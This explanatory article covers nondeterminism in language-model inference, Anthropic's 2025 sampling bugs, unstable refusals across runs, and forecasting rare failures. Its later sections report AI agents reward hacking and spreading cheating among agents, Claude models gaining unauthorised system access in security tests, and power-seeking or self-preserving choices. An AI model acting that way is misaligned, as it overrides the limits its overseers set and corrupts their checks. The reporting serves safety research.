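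In the company's speed test, Qwen3-8B generated 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each on a server with one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The improved version took about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The researchers had put little effort into making the batch-invariant version fast.

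Developers of inference software, the programs that run models on servers, adopted the method quickly. In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used inference program, had incorporated Thinking Machines Lab's code. vLLM, which the lab had modified for its experiments, now has a batch-invariant mode too. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation lists support for recent generations of NVIDIA GPUs, and vLLM also supports the mode on Huawei's Ascend chips.

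Reinforcement learning is one reason for the interest. Developers often generate a model's answers with one program and update its weights with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this mismatch. When they made the two programs agree exactly, training went smoothly without the correction.

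There are other ways to get repeatable output. Running the model with 32-bit numbers removed every change in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, but it needs roughly twice the memory and computation. Processing one request at a time also works, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* that this severely reduces how many requests a server can handle. They also object that batch-invariant code slows down every request, including those whose users don't need repeatable output. Their system generates tokens with the fast arithmetic and then checks them against a deterministic calculation. A later system, MarginGate, checks only the positions where the top two logits are close, about 19% of positions for Llama-3.1-8B.

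### What a seed fixes

When the temperature is above zero, a seed can make the random draws repeatable, because it is a number that determines the sequence of random numbers a program uses. It doesn't affect the arithmetic that produces the probabilities. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, A has a probability of 0.6652 at T = 1. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below 0.6652. Suppose the seed makes the draw 0.6651, so the program picks A. If a different batch size lowers A's probability to 0.6650, the program picks B with the same seed and draw.

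*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that sampling in vLLM with a fixed seed does not give identical results under ordinary batching. Full repeatability above T = 0 requires both a fixed seed and batch-invariant computation.

People who use a model through a commercial service can't choose how the server does its arithmetic. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments on eight models at T = 0 with fixed seeds. Models used through commercial services reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run locally. Researchers who run a model locally can control the software, the hardware and the other requests the server handles, which probably explains much of the gap.

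Many services no longer let users set the temperature to zero. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services, on labelling documents about medical devices. Eight of these fourteen combinations rejected T = 0, and four accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Within one day, ten of the fourteen changed the label for at least one prompt. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at T = 0 and without reasoning, and it still changed some labels. In another test with shorter prompts, it returned exactly the same text each time for each of the 49 prompts through Amazon's service. Repeatability can therefore depend on the prompts and the service as well as the model.

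### Model outputs as research data

Changing labels are a problem for researchers who use language models to turn text into data. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists four sources of variation: deliberate sampling, silent updates to the model, numerical rounding and the routing of tokens in mixture-of-experts models. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the sampling. Faults in a provider's sampling code could also cause variation. The paper concludes that exact reproduction is generally impossible with proprietary services. With an open-weight model, it depends on the complete hardware and software setup.

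Their example is sentiment classification of corporate filings. A model labels the tone of each company's report, and researchers use the labels in a regression, for instance to estimate how tone relates to a financial outcome. Variation in the labels affects the estimate.

Random errors in an explanatory variable usually pull its estimated effect towards zero. If true sentiment has a variance of 1 and each run of the model adds independent error with a variance of 0.25, a true effect of 0.50 would appear as 0.50 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.40 on average. Averaging the scores from five runs would reduce the error variance to 0.05 and raise the estimate to about 0.48. Averaging can't remove mistakes that the model makes on every run, and most of its mistakes at T = 0 are probably of that kind.

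Running the model only once also hides how much the estimate could change. Kim shows that measures based on a single run, which are common in research on financial archives, can produce unstable coefficients and spurious statistical significance. If one set of labels gives a p-value of 0.04 and another gives 0.07, a researcher who ran the model once would report whichever they got. The choice of measurement can matter even more. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), which uses three datasets, reports that this choice could turn a positive regression coefficient negative.

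Results vary even more widely when the model carries out the whole analysis. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models analyse data with two kinds of prompt at four temperatures, ten times for each combination. The results varied considerably across the 480 attempts, even between runs with identical settings.

Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and for replication packages, the files that let others repeat an analysis. They also give guidance to authors and to the journal data editors who check these packages. They mainly recommend treating a model's output as a draw from a distribution instead of a fixed measurement. Given the sources of variation they list, a reader would need to know the prompt, the temperature, the exact model version, the dates of the requests and, for a local model, the hardware and software. Saving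 the labels is especially useful, because others can then reproduce the regression exactly even if they can't reproduce the labels.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* proposes that a replication succeeds if it recovers the original study's distribution of results. Suppose ten runs of the original study gave effects between 0.38 and 0.43. A replication whose runs fell in about the same range would succeed, even if many individual labels differed. This standard is practical only if the original researchers ran the model several times and reported the spread.

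### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Batch-invariant computation does not make a model's answers more likely to be true. If the model had assigned the highest probability to a wrong birthplace for Feynman, all 1,000 batch-invariant runs would have given that same wrong answer.

Batch-invariant arithmetic can also hide a sign that a model is uncertain. Suppose a model labels two companies' filings "positive" or "negative", and gives "positive" a probability of 51% for one and 99% for the other. With batch-invariant arithmetic, greedy decoding labels both filings "positive" on every run. With ordinary arithmetic, the first label might change occasionally, because its two logits are only 0.04 apart, and a researcher who repeated the run might notice. If the model is well calibrated, about half of the labels it gives a 51% probability are wrong, even if they are the same on every run.

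*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference partly because a single fixed answer conceals this uncertainty. That is a good argument against relying on one greedy answer, but not against batch-invariant computation, which also works with sampling. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation, its deterministic mode supports temperatures above zero. A researcher can draw 50 labels for each filing at T = 1, using 50 recorded seeds, and see that the labels split almost evenly for one filing but not for the other. Anyone with the same model, software and hardware can then use those seeds to reproduce every label exactly.

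## A fault in the sampling code: Anthropic's service in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Claude began complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three faults in how it ran the models, two of which affected the choice of tokens. One gave high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. The other sometimes discarded the most probable token. Both could harm answers far more than the ordinary variation from batching, which changes a greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied.

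The dates and shares in the table come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published on September 17, 2025.

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from August 5 (fix began September 4) | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| High probability for wrong tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Not reported |
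| Most probable token dropped | Haiku 3.5, August 25 or 26 to September 4; possibly Opus 3 (until September 12) and Sonnet 4 | Not reported |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long texts. It became much more common after August 29, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic among servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. The two token faults did not affect Amazon's or Google's services.

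### Wrong tokens with high probability

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up the models then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very rare in that context. Besides foreign characters, this produced obvious syntax errors in code. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic said the problem on Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours.

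A high temperature can also produce foreign characters by making the unreliable tail more likely, but a lower temperature or a truncation sampler then helps. Neither would reliably help with this fault. Suppose faulty logits give a Thai token a probability of 60% and the right English word 40%. Top-p and min-p at their usual settings would keep both tokens, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the Thai token's probability to 69%.

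### Two levels of precision

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround for that case and later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision.

Claude's next-token probabilities were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The part of a TPU that does general arithmetic works in 32 bits, so by default the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, may convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, some of the steps that ranked tokens used 16 bits and others used 32.

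PyTorch's documentation gives 1.00390625 as an example of a number that can be stored exactly in 32-bit floating point but not in bfloat16. Suppose token A has a probability of 40.10% and token B has 40.00%. A ranks first in 32 bits, but both round to 40.04% in bfloat16, so a step that uses bfloat16 treats them as tied and may rank B first.

This kind of disagreement sometimes made the sampler drop the most probable token. For example, one step might set a cutoff at the highest 32-bit probability, 40.10%, and the next might compare 16-bit probabilities with it. A's 16-bit probability is 40.04%, so the sampler would discard A even though the cutoff was A's own 32-bit probability. This could happen even if every other token were much less probable.

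On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in another operation, approximate top-k, which began to drop the top token for a different reason.

### What approximate top-k should and shouldn't lose

Claude's sampler used top-p, typically at 0.99 or 0.999, so it had to find the most probable tokens at every step. This is slow on TPUs, partly because the model is spread over tens of chips or more. Approximate top-k saves time by sorting only some of the tokens. The standard method for TPUs, described in *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025), divides the tokens into buckets and sorts only the most probable token from each.

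Suppose six tokens have probabilities of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4%, and the buckets are (40, 4), (25, 15) and (10, 6). The method returns 40, 25 and 10 as the top three and misses 15, because it shared a bucket with 25. More buckets make such collisions rarer. *TPU-KNN* (2022), which introduced the method, estimates the average share of the true top K that it finds with L buckets:

expected recall = ((L − 1) / L)^(K − 1)

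With 40 tokens to find and 1,000 buckets, this gives 96%. The true figure is about 98%, because when two tokens share a bucket, the formula counts both as lost, but one survives.

As designed, the method always keeps the most probable token, because that token is the largest in whichever bucket it lands. The design can lose only lower-ranked tokens, a loss Anthropic had accepted as harmless. A bug in the compiled code caused the loss of the top token.

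The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors. This is consistent with the source code of JAX, Google's library for such programs, which uses the fast method only on TPUs and an ordinary sort elsewhere. Anthropic does not name the function it used, but it was likely JAX's.

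### Losing the top token at different temperatures

If the sampler drops A from the opening example, in which tokens A, B and C have logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities of B and C must then add up to 1.

| Temperature | A, working sampler | B, after losing A | C, after losing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 67% | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 62% | 38% |

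If A is the right answer, the fault reduces accuracy to zero at every temperature. The loss is largest with greedy decoding, where accuracy was 100%, and smallest at T = 2, where it was 51%. The fault could therefore reduce accuracy most for people who had chosen a low temperature for reliability. If B is the right answer, the fault raises accuracy, and with greedy decoding it rises from zero to 100%.

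The effect of dropping a token also depends on whether another token could replace it. In the middle of a story, the second most probable word is often as good as the first. But if the dropped token is a closing bracket in a line of code where nothing else makes sense, every remaining token is wrong, and a low temperature only selects the most probable wrong one.

### Why the evaluations missed it

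Before deploying a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and tried the change on a small group of users. These tests did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

Some invented figures show how small the effect on a benchmark could be. If the sampler dropped the top token at 0.1% of positions, about 18% of 200-token answers would contain at least one such error. If the model recovered from the error in nine out of ten of those answers, accuracy would fall by about 1.8 points. If only one request in ten reached an affected server, the average fall would be under 0.2 points. That would be too small to notice on a benchmark of 1,000 questions with accuracy around 80%, where each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

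*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect smaller declines with the same questions. The method compares the old and new systems question by question and counts only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 78.5% on 1,000 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2). But if 30 questions went from right to wrong and only 15 from wrong to right, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 2% if there were no real decline. With enough questions, the method can detect a fall of 0.3 percentage points.

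However many questions it used, an evaluation could have missed the bug if it ran with batch sizes that didn't trigger it or on servers without the fault. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes another criticism, from Hacker News commenter Mike Hearn, about "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. He has a point, since a program can check exactly whether the most probable token is still among the candidates, without a benchmark. But a test of that operation alone might have missed the bug, because the bug depended on the operations around it.

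### How Anthropic found and fixed the faults

User reports were the main evidence, but they were confusing because the three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different models. Complaints rose sharply on August 29 after the change in traffic, but the engineers did not at first connect the two. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

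On September 2, the engineers rolled back the configuration that had produced the foreign characters. They observed the top-k bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced two resolved faults on September 9 and added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

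Anthropic then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which it found was much faster than it had once been, and moved more of the sampling arithmetic to 32 bits. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The exact version can slightly change which tokens fall inside the top-p cutoff, so Anthropic said a few users might need to adjust their top-p setting.

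The postmortem explains how the two sampling faults worked, but it doesn't estimate how many requests or tokens they affected or give benchmark scores with and without them. It doesn't break down the harm by temperature or mention any effect on refusals or other safety behaviour. Anthropic describes the December workaround as a fix for temperature zero, so it is unclear whether requests at higher temperatures had been losing their top token before August.

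### The same weights with different behaviour

Willison notes that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. None of the three faults changed the weights, so a user who had selected a fixed version of Claude would still have received worse answers. A version number identifies the weights but not the sampler, the arithmetic or the server configuration, and a test result applies to the combination of all four that produced it.

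OpenAI had a similar fault in February 2024. According to its *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT produced nonsense because low-level code chose slightly wrong tokens on certain GPU configurations.

Open-source software has similar problems. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved reports of "silent errors" in vLLM and SGLang, in which the software kept running normally but the output got worse. About 19% came purely from numerical precision. In one case, an error in vLLM's attention code lowered the Gemma 3 model's accuracy on a benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months looking in the wrong places. When asked for the total of a sandwich order, the model answered $29 in a reference program and $100 in vLLM, and its written working was fluent both times.

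The prompt and product settings can also affect output quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another decline to three changes in its products, although the models' servers were working correctly. One change was an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from it, but it lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation in a later, broader set.

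### Monitoring a live sampler

Outsiders can watch for changes by repeatedly checking a model's probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints from ten providers and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. No provider they contacted confirmed the details of a change. The method is cheap and very sensitive, but it relies on probabilities computed before the sampler chooses a token, so it would probably miss a fault in which those probabilities were right but the sampler dropped the top token.

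Detecting that requires checking the tokens themselves. *DiFR* proposes checking them with a shared seed. Many samplers draw a token by adding random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the highest total. A checker with the same model and seed can add the same noise and see whether it gets the same token. Suppose that at T = 1 the noise for A, B and C is 0.3, 0.9 and −0.2, which makes the totals 2.3, 1.9 and −0.2. A working server returns A. If the server returns B instead, B's total is 0.4 below A's, a much larger gap than rounding usually causes.

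The researchers simulated a sampler that ignored the model's probabilities on 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32. Their standard score detected both faults in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it missed the top-2 fault when they allowed for differences between several types of hardware, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the checker used the same hardware and software as the server. (Their introduction blames the foreign characters in Claude's replies on the loss of the most likely tokens, but Anthropic attributes these symptoms to separate faults.)

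This check requires the model's weights, so for Claude, Anthropic would have to do it. A checker running on the same hardware and software as the server could also have the same compiler bug, drop the same token, and report a perfect match. A second check on different hardware would be less sensitive to small faults but more likely to catch a bug of this kind.

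## Refusals that change from run to run, and rare behaviour at scale

A model samples a refusal token by token, like any other reply, so it can refuse a harmful request on one run and answer it on the next. Most safety benchmarks collect only one reply per request. Larsen (*The Instability of Safety*, 2025) collected 20 replies per request from each of four tuned models and found that the outcome changed at least once for 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model.

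### Twenty replies to 876 harmful requests

Larsen took the requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and did not disguise them. Each model replied to every request at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature and no truncation sampler, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer with warnings, or a full answer. A request counts as flipped if a model's replies to it did not all get the same label.

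| Model | Replies that refused | Flipped, T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The average share of flipped requests rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1, and about half of that rise came between T = 0 and T = 0.3. The last column is higher than the others partly because it covers 20 runs instead of five, and extra runs can raise the number of flipped requests but not lower it.

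Gemma switched least often between refusing and complying, but it also refused least, so a consistent model is not necessarily a safe one. A higher temperature did not produce more harmful answers overall, as the share of full answers was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some replies at that temperature were too incoherent to be useful. This is plausible at least for Llama 3.1 8B, which had already lost accuracy on exam questions at T = 1 in La Rosa's experiment.

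The flips were concentrated in certain topics. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. These figures are rough, because they imply slightly more unstable requests than the study's total. But the order makes sense, since it is less clear whether a model should refuse to reproduce a song lyric than whether it should refuse to encourage self-harm.

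### Flips that come from the labels

Some of the flips were between a refusal and a partial answer, which many benchmarks would not distinguish. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of flipped requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting them as full answers gave 17.8%. How partial answers are counted matters more for newer models. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model to be as helpful as it safely can instead of simply refusing, so a partial answer may be what the developer wanted.

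The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also inconsistent, probably in part because it ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text on all five greedy runs for 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other requests, its inconsistency would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 flips at T = 0. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 such requests.

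A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. Counting only replies on which both judges agreed, 17.5% of requests still flipped, compared with 26.8% across all replies. Many of the flips at T = 0 may therefore be due to the judge's labelling, but that doesn't easily explain why Llama 3.1 8B's flips more than quadrupled between T = 0 and T = 1.

### How well one reply represents a model

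Larsen also found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of its five replies at the same temperature for 98.7% of requests at T = 0, 95.1% at T = 0.3, 92.8% at T = 0.7 and 90.3% at T = 1. A single reply matched the majority of all 20 replies, pooled across the four temperatures, 92.5% of the time, and the majority of ten replies matched it 97.8% of the time. Larsen recommends one reply per request for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

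These figures somewhat overstate how often a single reply matches the majority, because that reply is also counted when determining the majority. A larger problem is that the majority is the wrong standard for harmful behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a request on 19 of 20 runs. The majority label is "refusal", and a single test agrees with it 95% of the time. But an operator with thousands of users needs to know that the model does not refuse on one run in 20.

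### Whether base models refuse

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives the usual view, that base models do not refuse harmful requests because they have not learned to follow instructions. The paper also found that base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. In four pairs of base and tuned models, a pattern of activations associated with refusal was strong on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones, to about the same degree in both versions. This suggests that tuning works partly by connecting an existing distinction to refusal, but it doesn't show that the base model uses the pattern.

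More recent measurements show that a base model can refuse, but whether it does depends heavily on how its reply begins. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) fixed the first tokens of an Olmo base model's replies and let it continue. When the reply began with an apology, the model refused harmful requests but also harmless ones, such as how to stop a Python process. Two other openings used the same word and differed only in punctuation and spacing, yet 0.2% of replies to unsafe requests were harmful with one and 42.4% with the other. A single refusal rate for a base model therefore means little unless researchers also report how the replies began.

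Developers can also put refusals into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned web texts rated as seriously harmful into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. In one test before any fine-tuning, an ordinary base model gave harmful completions to 9.89% of the prompts, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions trained with reflections.

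The ordinary model's 9.89% doesn't mean that it refused the other 90%, because a base model can also avoid a harmful answer by changing the subject or writing nonsense. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) gives an extreme example in Hausa, a West African language. Its "base" model (the model before the paper's own fine-tuning) was scored as refusing all 500 harmful prompts. But a judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. The paper concludes that the model seemed safe mainly because it wrote Hausa badly.

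Tuning, then, lets a model refuse without a special opening and, ideally, only when the request is harmful. Larsen's four tuned models refused 79 to 93% of the time with no system prompt and no fixed opening. Yang and colleagues found that tuning greatly narrows the choice of first tokens, so it probably also makes refusals steadier, but nobody has yet tested this directly. Larsen included no base models and no harmless requests. Running the same procedure on matched pairs of base and tuned models, with both harmful and harmless requests, would show whether tuning makes refusals steadier and whether a model refuses too much.

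### What a greedy test cannot detect

Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses, and that at T = 1 the model begins a refusal 95% of the time and a harmful answer 5% of the time. Refusal is the more probable choice, so the model refuses every time under greedy decoding, however often a tester repeats the prompt. In 20 samples at T = 1, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Applying other temperatures to the same starting odds gives the following results.

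| Temperature | Harmful answers per run | At least one in 20 runs | At least one in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 5% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 64% | over 99.9% |

A greedy test can also make a model look worse than it is. If the harmful answer had a probability of 51%, the model would fail every greedy test but only about half of the runs at T = 1. A greedy test measures the share of requests for which a harmful answer is the most likely one, not the share of runs that end in harm.

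The strongest argument in *Stochastic CHAOS* is that tests with one fixed output per prompt systematically underestimate rare dangerous replies. The paper also reports that models which look reliable on a standard prompt often fail when the wording changes. That is a fair warning, but a tester could try many wordings at T = 0, so it isn't an argument against greedy decoding.

The same paper separates three goals that people often confuse: identical text on every run, a stable distribution of outputs, and a stable meaning. In Larsen's results for Qwen 2.5, meaning was much more stable than text. At T = 0, the text varied between runs for 82% of requests, but the label changed for only 9%. Someone who cares about refusals needs the meaning to stay the same and can usually tolerate changes in wording.

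### When fixed settings are the right choice

*Stochastic CHAOS* accepts that identical output is still useful for debugging, for checking that an update has broken nothing, and for some audits. Suppose a developer changes the system prompt and wants to know which refusals it affected. Some may have changed anyway, because at T = 1, Llama 3.1 8B's replies to about 207 of Larsen's 876 requests received mixed labels with no change to the prompt. If the developer fixes the seeds and uses batch-invariant arithmetic, the same prompt always gives the same reply, so any difference must come from the new system prompt. An engineer can likewise reproduce a reported failure exactly, and an auditor can confirm a developer's published results.

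Comparing models also requires running them at the same temperature. Llama flipped on 12.7% of requests at T = 0.3 and Gemma on 12.6% at T = 1, so a researcher who tested each model only at those settings would conclude that they were equally consistent. When both ran at T = 1, Llama flipped nearly twice as often as Gemma.

None of this requires greedy decoding, because recorded seeds make sampled runs repeatable too.

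### One in 100,000

Repeated testing works well for a failure that happens on 5% of runs, but much less well for very rare behaviour. If a behaviour has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring on each use, and the uses are independent, the earlier formula gives the chance of seeing it at least once.

| Independent uses | Chance of at least one occurrence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
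| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |

In 100,000 uses the behaviour occurs once on average, but the chance that it occurs at least once is only 63%, because it sometimes occurs twice or more and sometimes not at all. A test of 1,000 runs would miss it 99 times out of 100, and a service with a million uses a day would almost certainly produce it on the first day.

If n independent runs contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce no failures in n runs only about 5% of the time. So 1,000 runs without a failure rule out rates above roughly 0.3%. Ruling out rates above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

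Real uses are often not independent, especially when AI agents read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models on reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing each agent alone would miss this spread. Grouped failures are also harder to find by testing. Suppose failures average one per 100,000 uses but always come in groups of 50. The chance of seeing any failure in 100,000 uses is then 2%, compared with 63% if failures were independent, but when the problem does occur, it causes 50 failures at once.

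The rate also depends on which uses one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases in about 141,000 transcripts where it believed internet access was possible, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four cases in total, or one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to gain such access. All four cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are hardly independent.

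### Forecasting from a small test

Few developers can run 300,000 tests for every behaviour that worries them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for predicting rare failures from tests in which none occurred. The method relies on each query having some probability of producing the behaviour, even if every reply so far has been harmless.

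The method has three steps:

1. For each test query, measure the probability p that the model shows the behaviour. The researchers calculated it from the model's token probabilities for a particular harmful reply or, at greater cost, by sampling many replies.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
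3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line amounts to a power law:

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here, only one query in n has a probability above p(n), and C and k come from the fitted line. Suppose one test query in 10 has a probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 100 above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the law predicts that each further tenfold increase in n will shrink it by a quarter again.

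| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

A tester who sent each of the first 100 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of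 ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large ratio could be a small difference in practice.

For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast whether any query would produce harmful instructions more than half the time. Their forecasts were correct in 75% of cases.

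They also forecast whether some system prompt would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option on multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points when no test prompt had yet made the model favour such an option, which is when a forecast is most useful.

The method fits a line through ten points, which can shift a good deal with a different set of test queries, and its forecasts come without margins of error. The researchers could check them only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular service may receive billions of queries. They also assumed that users will send the same kinds of query after release as in the test, but people trying to misuse a model may not. Changing the temperature also changes every query's probability, so a forecast made at T = 1 doesn't apply to a service that runs at 0.5.

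### Safety results as rates

Some public safety tests now report how often a model fails instead of whether it passed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. For misuse, it gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds.

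| Model | Cheating, share of runs | Chemical misuse, per attempt | Biological misuse, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A pass-or-fail test with one run per scenario could not have produced the figure of 0.8%, since one failure in 25 scenarios is already 4%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. (The article describes the results as shares of scenarios, but the tracker defines them as shares of runs.)

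Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. That is clearly lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%, but the margins of error are too wide for a precise ranking of the models that rarely cheat. Running the same 25 scenarios more times would improve the estimates for those scenarios, but we would learn little about how the models behave on other tasks.

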